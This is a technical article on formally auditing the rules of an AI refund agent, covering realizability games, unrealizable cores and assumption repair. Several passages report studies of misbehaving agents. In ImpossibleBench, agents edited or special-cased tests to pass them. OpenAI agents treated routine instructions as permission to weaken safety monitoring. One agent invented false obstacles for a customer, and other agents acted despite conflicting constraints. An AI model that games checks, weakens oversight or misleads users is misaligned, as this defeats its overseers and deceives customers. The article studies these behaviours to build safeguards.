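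Ordinary Cedar rules cannot do this because they depend only on the current request. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, developers now write AgentCore's rules in Dogwood, a Cedar-compatible language whose rules can also depend on earlier calls in the same session. An agent that pays 450 today and 450 in a new session tomorrow could still get past such a rule, so the running total should be stored with the order. Anyone who uses Dogwood outside Amazon's service must also supply a trustworthy record of past calls. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS released its free interpreter for testing the language and advises against using it to authorize calls in production.

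The refund rules also allow anything they don't mention, because R1 to R6 only restrict. If the shop gave the agent a new `issue_voucher` tool, the only rule that applied would be R6, which requires verification, so the agent could send a verified customer a voucher of any value. Cedar and Dogwood instead block every call that no rule permits, so the new tool would stay blocked. But if a rule permits a tool without mentioning one of its arguments, that argument can still take any value.

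Floors and ceilings can have the same gap. AutoCedar creates them only for actions that the requirements mention, so if the finished policy allows some other action, no check rejects it. Agents can also infer permission that nobody gave, as in two cases OpenAI described in October 2026, when its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. For the refund agent, the overseer can add a ceiling that allows only the six approved tools. `issue_voucher` would then produce a counterexample as soon as it appeared in the tool schema.

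## Testing whether the agent can always keep the rules

The corrections so far have mostly taken options away from the refund agent. It may no longer pay by bank transfer during an outage, and a running total stops it from splitting a large refund into small ones. But R4 still requires it to pay every verified customer within three steps. If an overseer tightens the prohibitions without changing the obligation, the agent can face situations where it must break either a prohibition or the obligation. An auditor should therefore run this test last, on the corrected rules.

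### A game against the environment

Reactive synthesis is the branch of computer science that builds programs automatically from temporal rules. Its researchers treat the question of whether a system can always keep its rules as a game between two players (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2013). The system, here the refund agent, has to satisfy the rules, while the environment tries to make it violate them. In each round the environment moves, and the agent then makes a tool call or waits. The agent wins if the finished run keeps every rule.

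The auditor treats the supervisor as an opponent because the agent must cope with every sequence of events, and an opponent looking for a sequence the agent can't cope with will find one if it exists. This doesn't require believing that the supervisor is hostile.

A strategy tells a player what to do after every possible history of moves. The rules are realizable if the agent has a strategy that always wins, and otherwise the environment has a counterstrategy. With two rounds, e for the environment's moves and a for the agent's, satisfiability and realizability ask different questions:

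satisfiable: ∃e₁ ∃a₁ ∃e₂ ∃a₂ such that the rules hold

realizable: ∀e₁ ∃a₁ ∀e₂ ∃a₂ such that the rules hold

The sign ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the second line, the agent chooses a₁ after seeing e₁ but before seeing e₂.

### A verified customer asks for 600

Suppose a verified customer asks for a refund of 600, the order is not in dispute, and the gateway is working. R2 requires a supervisor's approval because the amount is above 500, and R4 requires payment within three steps. Whether the agent can keep both rules depends only on what the supervisor does.

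A state of this game records how many steps have elapsed (0 to 3) and whether the supervisor has approved, which makes eight states. In each round the supervisor approves or stays silent, and then the agent pays or waits. Approval is permanent. The agent loses if three steps pass without a payment. The game is easier than the agent's real task because it treats the approval request as already sent, and sending it would take a step.

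The auditor finds the winning states by working backwards from the payment:

1. Mark "paid in time" as a winning position.
2. Mark every state from which the agent, whatever the supervisor does next, has a move that leads to a winning position.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The first pass marks the three states in which the agent has approval and at least one step left, because the agent can pay immediately. The second pass checks the states without approval. If the supervisor stays silent in one of them, the agent is not allowed to pay, and waiting only takes it to a later state without approval. None of those states is marked, so the computation stops.

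| Steps elapsed | No approval yet | Approval given |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Payment depends on the supervisor | Agent can force payment |
| 1 | Payment depends on the supervisor | Agent can force payment |
| 2 | Payment depends on the supervisor | Agent can force payment |
| 3 | Too late | Too late |

The agent can force payment from three of the eight states, but not from the start state at the top of the middle column. R2 and R4 are satisfiable together, because the supervisor might approve in the first round and the agent could then pay. They are unrealizable because the supervisor might say nothing for three rounds. This silence is a counterstrategy even if it is unintentional, such as when the supervisor is at lunch.

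The result depends on an earlier correction. Before the overseer introduced the running total, the agent could have kept both rules as written by paying 300 twice without asking anybody. The rules were realizable only because of this loophole. When an auditor closes a loophole, the agent may lose its only way of meeting an obligation, and a realizable set of rules can become unrealizable.

The order of moves within a round also matters. Suppose the supervisor were certain to approve by the third round. If the supervisor moves first, the agent sees the approval just in time to pay, but if the agent moves first, the approval arrives after the agent's last chance to pay. The auditor should use the same order as the real system, which here means finding out whether the checker reads the approval system before or after the agent commits to its call.

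### What the computation costs

A game with eight states fits on a sheet of paper. For larger rule sets, the backward pass is still fast, but software first has to turn the rules into a game, which can be enormous. Heim and Dimitrova note that in full temporal logic, a formula of length n can need an automaton (a map of states and transitions that tracks what the formula still requires) with around 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 5 could need more than four billion states.

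The restricted logic GR(1) avoids this step. Its assumptions and guarantees may contain only three kinds of condition: conditions on how the run starts, conditions that apply at every step and mention only the current step and the next, and conditions of the form G F p, "p happens again and again". Alur and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that software can solve such games in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows with a fixed power of the number of states. The number of states still doubles with every true-or-false statement the auditor adds.

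R2 already fits the form. R4 has a three-step deadline, so the auditor adds a counter that starts at the request and goes up by one at each step. This turns the deadline into a condition on single steps, namely that the counter never reaches 3 without a payment. The game above recorded the steps elapsed in the same way.

Customer conversations end, which suggests using rules over finite runs instead. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) describes how software solves these games. The software builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that keep the rules, then works backwards from the accepting states in time polynomial in the automaton's size. That size can again be doubly exponential in the length of the rules, though De Giacomo and colleagues note that this is rare in practice. No method can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. For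 a policy like the refund agent's, an auditor is likely to spend far more time deciding what the supervisor and the gateway can do than waiting for the software to finish.

Their definition lets the agent decide when the run ends. The agent can stop and win as soon as the run so far satisfies the rules. In a chat, however, the customer may leave first. If the customer asks for a refund and immediately closes the window, R4 fails, because an X formula is always false at the last step. De Giacomo and colleagues also use a "weak next" operator, which is always true at the last step. Writing R4 with weak next would let the deadline lapse when the conversation ends. The overseer may not want that, since the agent can still refund a customer who has left. In that case, the run should continue until the agent has dealt with the request.

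### An idle agent passes

An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions, so a set of rules containing only prohibitions passes a realizability test even if it is unworkable. R4 prevents this in the game about 600, but only because that game begins after the customer has been verified. If it began with the customer's first message, the agent could win by never starting the identity check.

The auditor therefore has to include the purpose of the task among the guarantees. For the refund agent, the goal could be that if a customer asks for a refund within the floor and answers the identity questions correctly, the agent pays it. This goal is stronger than the floor, which only defines the calls the rules must permit, because it requires that the agent be able to get the refund paid. With this goal included, the original R6 would fail the test.

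A guarantee at run time can have the same gap. Kamath and colleagues proved that every tool call their checker allows leaves the run compliant, meaning that at least one continuation would keep the rules. If the language model cannot produce an acceptable call within its allotted attempts, the software inserts a call named `emit_error`, which records a message and changes nothing else. No rule can mention that call, so the run stays compliant. An agent could emit errors indefinitely and remain compliant at every step.

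In tests on τ-bench, agents with the checker completed between 35% of ordinary tasks within the rules (the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on airline tasks) and 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail tasks), which were higher shares than without the checker. The agents' conformance score was 100%, but it would have been the same if they had completed no tasks, so an overseer who sees only that score can't tell whether the agent can do its job.

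A test for "at least one continuation" also warns too late. In the game about 600, it would pass all three states in which payment depends on the supervisor, because the supervisor might still approve. It would report a problem only once the deadline could no longer be met.

Assumptions give the agent another way to win without doing its work, because the guarantees no longer bind it once an assumption fails. Suppose the overseer assumes that the supervisor answers within two steps unless more than five requests are waiting. If the agent sends six requests, the exception applies, so the assumption still holds even if the supervisor answers late. Without the exception, six requests might make the assumption false, and the agent would then not have to make any payments. To test for this, the auditor can run the game again with the agent's goal changed to making an assumption false, and check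 that the agent loses.

### Checking the states where repairs begin

If the starting state is winning, a winning strategy exists, but a language-model agent may not follow it. Once it has an approval, the refund agent could use its three steps to look up the order again and check the gateway, which the rules allow, and miss the deadline. Failed tool calls can also put the agent in a state that the winning strategy would never have reached.

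Suppose the supervisor approves the 600 in the first round and the agent tries to pay it to the card, but the gateway fails. The obvious fallback is store credit. The overseer decided earlier that an approval covers one amount sent to one destination, so the card approval does not cover store credit. The agent starts the fallback with one step gone and no valid approval, which is a losing state. An auditor who assumed that payments always succeed would have recorded the agent as safe from the moment the supervisor approved.

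Checking these states adds little work, because the backward computation already produces the whole winning region, which is the set of all states from which the agent can win. The auditor can list the states that follow each kind of failure (a payment that does not go through, a supervisor who refuses, a status service that times out) and look up each one along with the starting state. From a losing state, no repair is certain to keep the rules. The checker could also use the winning region while the agent runs and refuse any move that leaves it, which would stop the agent from idling until it can no longer meet its deadline.

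A repair must account for what has already happened. De Giacomo and colleagues study a similar problem, in which an agent receives a new goal while still pursuing an old one. The agent must satisfy the new goal from that moment on and the old goal from the beginning. Their method runs the old goal's automaton on the history so far, combines it with a fresh automaton for the new goal, and solves the resulting game. If the agent has a winning strategy in that game, it can switch to that strategy without endangering the old goal.

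For the refund agent, this means R4's deadline runs from the customer's request. A checker that treated each repaired plan as a new run would allow three more steps every time, so an agent that repaired its plan often enough would never be late. This mistake is easy to make in a system that checks whole plans, because each plan the checker receives starts at its own first step.

### Short explanations of a lost game

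Staying silent is an unusually simple counterstrategy for the supervisor. Alur and colleagues discuss a small device that receives requests and must eventually grant each one. The environment controls a "request" signal and a "clear" signal, and the device controls a "grant" signal and a "valid" signal. While clear is on, valid must be off, and the device must issue a valid grant again and again. The environment wins by keeping request and clear on forever, because valid then stays off and the device can never issue a valid grant. A reader can follow this example because it has only four signals, but Alur and colleagues warn that counterstrategies for larger systems can be hard to understand.

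Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for the shortest sequence of events that defeats the system. A shield is a component that watches an agent and overrides any action that would break a safety rule. It can promise safety only if its rules are realizable. In their first example the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the system picks a whole number y, under the rule

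G((x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x)).

If x is below 2, y must be above 1 at the next step. If x is 2 or more, y must be below x at the same step. The environment plays x = 1 and then x = 2. At the second step, the first move requires y to be above 1 and the second requires it to be below 2. No whole number satisfies both, so the system loses in two steps whatever it does.

To find this, the software writes out a copy of the rule for each step and asks the solver

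∃x₀, x₁ ∀y₀, y₁: the rule fails.

It tries one step first and finds nothing, because the requirement on the next value of y falls outside the window. With two steps, the solver returns x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2. Rodríguez and colleagues call such a fixed sequence an unconditional explanation, because it works whatever the system does. The refund agent's explanation, "silent, silent, silent", is also unconditional.

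Some losing games have no unconditional explanation, because the environment has to react to the system's moves. Another of the paper's examples has both kinds. The environment opens with a number between 5 and 9. If the system answers with a negative y, its next y must be above 9, and otherwise its next y must be at most 9. The environment then chooses its second number to contradict whichever requirement applies. This conditional explanation takes two steps, while the shortest unconditional one takes four. An overseer may still find the unconditional one easier to read, because it is just a list of events.

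Any explanation that the software finds proves that the rules are unrealizable, but they may still be unrealizable if it finds none. A search for fixed sequences can miss a problem altogether. A conditional search will find every violation of this kind of safety rule if it looks far enough ahead, but nobody knows in advance how far that is for rules in general. The refund game is easier because R4's deadline settles it within three rounds.

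Searching many steps ahead takes much longer when the environment can react. Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight sets of industrial requirements, each in two versions. With their faster method, a 100-step unconditional search took about 20 seconds or less, including preparation. A ten-step conditional search took between six and 90 minutes, and half of the 20-step conditional searches did not finish. An auditor should try the unconditional search first and keep the conditional one for short deadlines.

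An explanation can also reveal that the auditor's model of the environment is wrong. In a case study, Rodríguez and colleagues had a drone fly towards a goal past dangerous zones while wind pushed it off course. One explanation showed wind so strong that the drone could not avoid a collision. Another depended on the wind reversing direction from one step to the next, which the specification allowed but which is unlikely in real wind. When an explanation is unrealistic, the auditor needs a better model of the environment. The refund agent's explanation is realistic, so the overseer has to change something about the rules or the supervisor.

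### What agents do when they cannot comply

An agent in a losing state still has to produce a next action. Ideally, it would stop and tell somebody, but in experiments with impossible instructions, many agents do something else.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. One version changed a single expected result, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by violating its instructions. On 349 tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that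 recognised the tests, or that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer accordingly.

Two of their findings are relevant to delegated repair. Letting the agents submit several times, with feedback on which tests had failed, raised the average rate of cheating on the contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. A repair loop gives an agent the same kind of feedback after each rejected plan. When the agents could submit a message that flagged the task for a human and ended the attempt, the rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3 model. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

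Stricter prompts also reduced cheating, though unevenly across models and tasks. On shorter programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest one, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger projects, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even under a strict prompt. An overseer should not rely on instructions to prevent cheating when the agent cannot keep the rules.

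*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task is sound and the other differs by a single change that makes acting wrong. An agent gets a pair right if it completes the sound task and abstains from the other, either by declining or by asking for clarification. In the category where the change introduces conflicting constraints, the 17 models completed 90% of the sound tasks on average but abstained from only 41% of the conflicting ones. They got both right in 33% of pairs, while an agent that acted at random would get at most 25%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best in this category with 69%, and GPT-5.4 scored 19%.

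Models that improved at completing tasks did not reliably improve at holding back, or vice versa. Across successive versions, the Claude and Gemini models became better at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks and worse at declining them. An overseer who upgrades the model should repeat this kind of test, since a more capable agent may be less likely to stop.

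The order of actions also matters. In one of these tasks, the instructions for rebooking a flight contradicted each other, and seven models cancelled the existing flight before they mentioned the problem. The refund agent could similarly call `notify_customer` to announce a refund of 600 before discovering that the supervisor isn't answering, because no rule requires approval before the announcement. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) examined a related problem, tasks that an agent's tools cannot complete, and again the agents frequently carried on. Failed attempts used considerably more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than stopping early did.

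Agents that cannot act may also mislead the customer about the reason. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) gave GPT-4o the role of a bank employee who had to help with a billing question but could not reach the billing data. They then forbade its honest responses one by one, such as dropping its role or citing policy. The agent invented no obstacles in 360 turns when every honest response was allowed. When some or all were forbidden, it invented obstacles in six of eight 60-turn sessions. In a separate run, it blamed a delayed "hand-off" between two computer systems that its instructions never mentioned.

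They call this behaviour spontaneous, which is too strong. By that stage the instructions permitted plausible explanations and hinted at this strategy, and a second model was pressing the agent for answers. The experiment also tested only one model, an old one. But the contrast between the two conditions is clear and is consistent with the effect of the human flag in the programming tasks. Both results suggest that an overseer can prevent much of the bad behaviour by leaving the agent an honest way to stop.

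*AgentHabit* (2026) provides labels for transcripts of such cases, based on whether the agent says the request is infeasible, says so and offers an alternative, silently changes the request, or pretends to have met it. For the customer who wants 600, the alternative might be 500 now and the rest after approval, and the silent change would be to pay 500 without comment. Under the labelling instructions, the reader first checks whether the constraints can all be met, without relying on the agent's answer. The winning region gives the auditor that information for every state.

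Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo suggest, but have not tested, a check during deployment. Before each reply, the surrounding software would test whether the agent's active constraints are jointly satisfiable and hand over to a human if they are not. This would catch constraints that no reply could meet, but it would miss the refund agent's problem until the third step, because until then the supervisor might still approve. If the software used the winning region, it could hand the case over as soon as the customer asks for 600, while there is still time to find a supervisor.

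## Locating clashing rules and choosing what to change

The game about the refund of 600 involved only R2 and R4 because the auditor already suspected that pair. Usually an auditor learns only that the whole set is unrealizable. Someone then has to find which rules clash before the overseer can decide what to change.

### Dropping one rule at a time

An unrealizable core is a group of rules that the agent cannot follow all at once, but that becomes realizable if the auditor drops any one of them. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) describes several ways to find one. All rely on the fact that adding a rule can never make an unrealizable set realizable, because it demands more of the agent without further restricting the environment.

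The simplest way to find a core is the deletion method. The auditor removes one rule and tests whether the rest are realizable. If they are still unrealizable, the rule isn't needed for the clash and stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. After one pass through the rules, those that remain form a core. A restored rule never needs a second check, because later deletions only shrink the set, and a realizable set stays realizable when it loses rules.

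The auditor uses the corrected rules for the refund agent. R2 includes the running total, R3 uses the dispute status in the payment record, R5 names store credit, and R6 covers only state-changing tools. Every check starts with a verified customer who has just asked for a refund, because otherwise the agent could satisfy R4 by never verifying anyone. The auditor also assumes that a card payment goes through whenever the status service reports no outage, and that store credit always works.

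| Rule dropped | Rules tested | Result | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R2, R3, R4, R5, R6 | Unrealizable | Stays out |
| R2 | R3, R4, R5, R6 | Unrealizable | Stays out |
| R3 | R4, R5, R6 | Realizable | Goes back in |
| R4 | R3, R5, R6 | Realizable | Goes back in |
| R5 | R3, R4, R6 | Unrealizable | Stays out |
| R6 | R3, R4 | Unrealizable | Stays out |

The six checks show that R3 and R4 clash. If a verified customer has contested the charge with the bank and also asks the shop for a refund, R3 forbids the payment and R4 requires it within three steps. The agent cannot close the dispute, so it cannot guarantee that it will satisfy both rules. The overseer had left this question about disputed orders open when reading the prose.

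Correcting R3 during the audit created this clash. The first version of R3 read a flag that did not exist, so it never blocked a payment and could not conflict with anything. Once the overseer tied R3 to a real field, it began to block payments that R4 requires. A vacuous rule can hide a conflict in this way, and an auditor who had tested realizability before vacuity would have missed this one. The auditor therefore has to test realizability again after every correction.

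Software can report a wrong core if it first translates rules into smaller pieces. R4's deadline, for example, needs a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one at each step. If the software searches for a core only among the rules and treats the counter's definition as fixed background, it may return rules that do not clash by themselves, because the clash also depends on the counter. Maoz and Shalom show that such a search can even return an empty core. Their software includes counter definitions in the search and links each piece to the line that the engineer wrote.

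### Finding the other cores

The deletion method finds only one core, and which one depends on the order of the checks. If the auditor had started with R6 and worked back to R1, the method would have found R2 and R4, the pair from the game about 600. An overseer who sees only one of the two cores may repair it and believe the work is done.

Maoz and Shalom's algorithm Punch finds all the cores. It starts from any one core and takes each of its members out of the *full* set in turn. For the refund agent, the first core is R3 with R4:

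1. Take R3 out of the full set. The other five rules are still unrealizable, so they contain another core.
2. Take R4 out of the full set. The other five rules are realizable, so every core contains R4.
3. Search for a core among the five rules without R3. This finds R2 with R4.
4. Take R2 out of those five as well. The remaining four are realizable, so there are no more cores.

Changing a single rule can make the set realizable only if that rule is in every core, and the overseer can see from steps 1 and 2 that only R4 is. The alternative is to change both R2 and R3, which would mean paying large refunds without approval and paying customers who may also get their money back from the bank. R4 is the rule to change because it is a promise of quick service, while R2 and R3 protect the shop's money.

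This conclusion holds even without the assumption about card payments. The gateway could then reject three payments in a row while its status service reported no outage. R5 would rule out store credit, and R4 and R5 would form a third core, which also contains R4.

Maoz and Shalom's main example is a lift serving three floors, each with a request button. The lift starts on the first floor, must not move up unless somebody has pressed a button, and must visit every floor again and again. If nobody presses a button, it can never leave the first floor. The specification has six cores, all of which contain the rule against moving up without a request. One core consists of that rule, the starting floor and the duty to visit the second floor. An engineer who saw only that core might try changing the starting floor, which would not help.

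Unrealizable specifications usually seem to have several cores. Maoz and Shalom examined 40 unrealizable specifications for Lego robots, written by third-year computer science students. Twenty-eight had more than one core, 14 had at least five, and four had at least a hundred. A core typically contained about five of roughly 25 guarantees, which narrows the search considerably. Maoz and Shalom did not test the cores with users, and the students had no earlier experience with temporal logic, so it is unknown whether engineers find the cores helpful.

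Six rules need only a handful of checks, but with hundreds of rules each check can be slow. An older method, delta debugging, saves time by trying to discard large blocks of rules at once. Maoz and Shalom's QuickCore builds on this by first trying to discard the guarantees that something must happen repeatedly, because these slow the realizability test most. If the set is unrealizable without them, QuickCore discards them all, together with all assumptions of the same form. On the newer group of student specifications, where delta debugging took more than 100 seconds, QuickCore took 1.5% of that time on average. It was slower only on some problems that delta debugging solved within a tenth of a second.

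Listing every core can take very long because the number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of rules. Punch found all the cores of 36 of the 40 student specifications within ten minutes each, while a simpler search did so for fewer than half. An auditor who runs out of time can stop after the equivalent of steps 1 and 2, which need only one core and one extra check for each rule in it.

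### Assuming the problem away

An unrealizable set can become realizable if the overseer assumes more about the environment, and software can propose these assumptions. The method of Alur and colleagues computes a counterstrategy and looks for simple statements that hold on all its runs, such as "at some point, p happens". Negating such a statement gives a candidate assumption, "p never happens", that rules out the counterstrategy. The software adds a candidate and tests realizability again. If the environment still has a counterstrategy, the software repeats the search with that one. It discards candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, because a contradiction would release the agent from every guarantee.

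The proposed assumptions can make the rules satisfiable without solving the designer's problem. In one example, a device must issue valid grants but may not do so while a "clear" signal is on. The software offered three sets of assumptions, two of which amount to "clear never comes on". Alur and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be what the designer intended, since a designer who included the signal presumably expected somebody to use it. The third, milder set assumes that the request signal is off again and again, and that whenever it is off, the clear signal is off at that step and the next.

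For the refund of 600, the counterstrategy is a supervisor who never approves. The assumption that rules this out is that the supervisor approves within two steps of being asked. Under this assumption, R2 and R4 are realizable together, because the agent can ask in its first step, have the approval by the third, and then pay.

But this assumption makes R2 pointless, because R2 exists so that a supervisor can refuse, and the assumption rules out refusals. If the agent owes its guarantees only while the assumptions hold, a real refusal would break the assumption and leave the agent free to pay the 600 anyway. Assuming only that the supervisor *answers* within two steps is more realistic, but it is not enough, because the agent cannot pay after a "no". Neither assumption affects the clash between R3 and R4. To remove that clash, the overseer would have to assume that customers never contest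 a charge, which would make R3 pointless too.

Searches of this kind also accumulate unneeded assumptions, because each round adds one and a later assumption may rule out everything the earlier ones did. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, remove them during the search. Their software records which counterstrategies each assumption rules out, and deletes an assumption if others rule out all the same ones. In their version of the device example, the older search returns two assumptions, of which only the second is needed: the clear signal is off again and again, and it is off whenever the valid signal was off one step before.

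Both searches ran for 24 hours on each of six specifications. For a robot that sorts Lego pieces by colour, the older search returned solutions of three to six assumptions, while every solution from the new search had only one. Shorter solutions are an advantage because an overseer has to judge whether each assumption is true. However, the new search usually found fewer solutions. For the largest of three versions of a hardware protocol, it found none, while the older search found ten. A combination of the two searches found three solutions for that version, one of which showed that all ten of the older search's solutions were longer than necessary.

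*Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) presents two algorithms. The first can suggest many different repairs but sometimes finds none when one exists. The second is complete but suggests only one repair. Choosing an assumption requires a judgement about the world, so an overseer will usually want several repairs to choose from and will use the second algorithm when the first finds none.

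### Keeping as many rules as possible

Instead of assuming more, the overseer can accept that the agent will sometimes break a rule and ask for a strategy that keeps as many rules as it can. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for finite runs. Each rule gets a value, and software looks for the strategy with the highest total. The paper distinguishes three meanings of "highest" and illustrates them with a robot that should visit five rooms. One path leads to Room 1 for certain. The other leads to a switch that the environment controls, and then to either Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5.

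- *Max-guarantee* synthesis counts only what the robot can promise before it sets off, so it chooses Room 1.
- *Max-observation* synthesis counts what the robot will have achieved by the end in the worst case. It chooses the switch, since the robot then visits two rooms whichever way the switch is set.
- *Incremental* max-observation synthesis also takes advantage of good luck along the way. If a door happens to give the robot access to a third room, it goes there, even though two rooms would have satisfied the original promise.

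Suppose all six refund rules have the same value. Max-guarantee synthesis then drops R4 and keeps the other five, because keeping R4 would mean dropping two others. The resulting agent never has to pay anyone. Max-observation synthesis can also ensure that five rules hold in every conversation, but the total is the same whichever rule the agent breaks. On a disputed order, the agent might pay and break R3, since this scores as well as withholding payment and breaking R4.

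The overseer can prevent this by giving R4 a lower value than the rest. With these values, the incremental version does roughly what a sensible employee would. It pays in time whenever the supervisor approves and no dispute is open, and when it has to break a rule, it breaks only the deadline. But it leaves the customer without an answer when it misses the deadline, because no rule describes what the agent owes instead of a payment. The result is also a strategy, meaning a complete list of moves, and a language-model agent does not follow such a list, so the checker still needs a rule.

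The computation is practical. Cao and colleagues tested their software on 1,145 unrealizable specifications of 2 to 50 rules each. It solved 1,060 with the max-guarantee method and between 1,005 and 1,008 with the others, running on a laptop with a limit of 300 seconds. Max-observation synthesis could guarantee a higher total than max-guarantee synthesis on only 16 specifications, so the choice between the two rarely affected the total in these benchmarks.

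### Rewriting R4

The remaining option is to weaken R4 so that it requires only what the agent can always do. The obvious wording is "within three steps, pay the refund or decline it". This makes the set realizable, because the agent can decline when payment is impossible, but it also allows the agent to decline refunds it could pay. An agent that turned down every customer, including the one owed 120 on an undisputed order, would keep all six rules, and the realizability test would not detect the problem.

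The permission to decline therefore needs limits of its own, just as the permission to pay does. The overseer could allow a refusal only while a dispute is open, or after the supervisor has refused or has stayed silent for two steps. This resolves both clashes in their basic form, but the exact wording needs some care:

- **R4, revised.** Within three steps of a refund request from a verified customer, pay it or decline it. Decline only if R3 forbids the payment, or if R2 requires an approval that the supervisor has refused or that the agent still lacks two steps after first asking.

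The rule refers to R3 instead of "an open dispute" because R3 also blocks payment when the record has no dispute status. With the simpler wording, the agent could neither pay nor decline in that case. The rule mentions R2 to stop the agent from asking for an approval it doesn't need on a refund of 120 and then declining because nobody replied.

The phrase "still lacks" covers an outage between approval and payment. Suppose the supervisor approves 600 to the card in the second step, and the gateway goes down before the agent can pay. Store credit needs a new approval, because an approval covers one destination. The agent asks again, but by the third step the supervisor has been silent about the new question for only one step. If the rule required two silent steps after each question, the agent could neither pay nor decline in time. Counting from its first question lets it decline.

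That count leaves a small loophole, since an agent could use up the time by first asking for approval of a payment that R5 forbids. The checker should therefore start the count only when the agent asks to pay the full amount to a destination that R5 allows at that moment.

The agent can now always keep the rules from the start if it asks for any necessary approval in its first step. If it looks up the order again first, it may reach the deadline with neither an approval nor a permitted reason to decline. A checker that blocks moves out of the winning region would prevent this.

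| Change | R2 with R4 | R3 with R4 | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that the supervisor approves within two steps | Resolved | Still clash | R2 becomes a formality |
| Allow "paid or declined" | Resolved | Resolved | The agent may decline everything |
| Allow a refusal only for the listed reasons | Resolved | Resolved | Some customers have to ask again after a slow reply |

The side effect in the last row is a real drawback, because a customer can be refused just because the supervisor was at lunch, without anyone having decided to refuse. The shop can make this less of a problem by having the agent give the reason and pass the case to a person. In programming experiments by Zhong and colleagues, some models cheated much less when they had a similar honest way to stop.

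### Assumptions the agent can break

Each assumption that remains after a repair may let the agent avoid its duties by making the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player shortly before the end.

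The refund agent could do the same to the supervisor. Suppose the overseer had kept the original R4 and assumed, among other things, that at most five questions to the supervisor are open at any time. An agent that serves several customers at once could open a sixth, which would break the assumption and release the agent from all its remaining obligations.

This can cause harm even if the agent doesn't plan it. Bloem and colleagues also describe an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes at a time. When the 101st arrives, the system formally fulfills its task whatever it does next, so it may stop serving all of them. They propose four goals for a well-behaved system, which the table applies to the refund agent.

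| Goal | Meaning | How the refund agent could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Be correct | Keep the guarantees if the assumptions hold | The supervisor approves in time, but the agent still misses the deadline |
| Don't be lazy | Keep whatever guarantees it can after an assumption fails | Six questions are open, so the agent stops paying small refunds that need no approval |
| Never give up | Try even where success depends on others | The agent declines 600 without asking the supervisor, who might have agreed |
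| Cooperate | Help the environment keep the assumptions, or at least allow it to | The agent floods the supervisor with questions |

The usual conditional, "if the assumptions hold, then so do the guarantees", achieves only the first goal. GR(1) synthesis uses a stricter reading, under which the agent must keep its step-by-step rules for at least as long as the environment keeps its own. The agent then can't break a rule now and still satisfy the specification by forcing the environment to break an assumption later. The stricter reading doesn't help with the six questions, because opening them breaks no rule.

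Another remedy is to require that the environment can satisfy its assumptions whatever the agent does. The auditor can check this by running the realizability test with the roles of agent and environment swapped. A supervisor who answers one question at a time would fail, since six questions can arrive at once. Bloem and colleagues consider this requirement rather strong because it also rejects some harmless assumptions.

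They also describe controllers that call a human operator when the environment starts to behave as a counterstrategy would. The controller must call early enough to be useful, and only when needed. For the refund agent, that could mean alerting a second supervisor after the first silent step. None of the eleven approaches they compare achieves all four goals.

Five of the six refund rules only restrict what the agent does, so it can keep them in any environment, if necessary by not acting. These rules therefore don't need to depend on assumptions. If the checker enforces them unconditionally and attaches assumptions only to R4, a broken assumption can prevent a customer from being paid promptly, but it can never allow a payment without verification or approval.

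The overseer should also assign each condition to whoever controls it. The agent controls how many questions it opens, so "at most five open questions" should be one of its rules. The assumption about the supervisor becomes "answers within two steps while at most five questions are open". An agent with six open questions has then broken a rule, instead of making the assumption false and freeing itself from all its rules.

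### Testing for a way out

*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) shows how to use an ordinary synthesis tool to detect assumptions that the agent can make false. The auditor adds a guarantee that nobody can fulfil, written G F false, and solves the game again. The agent can no longer win by keeping its guarantees, so if it still wins from some state, it must be making an assumption false. On a finite run, the auditor can use an impossible guarantee that must be met when the conversation ends.

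Ehlers and Raman demonstrate this with two robots that share a small workspace. The first robot must travel back and forth between two corners. The specification assumes that when the robots are next to each other and the first one stays put, the second will eventually move. The specification is realizable, but when they add the impossible duty, the first robot can still win from some positions by trapping the second in a corridor, where it cannot move and is forced to violate the assumption. They then reword the assumption so that it does not apply while the second robot is in the top row. The specification remains realizable, and the first robot can no longer force a violation from any position.

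In the refund example, the agent wins the altered game by opening six questions. Once the limit is one of its own rules, the agent can no longer win this way.

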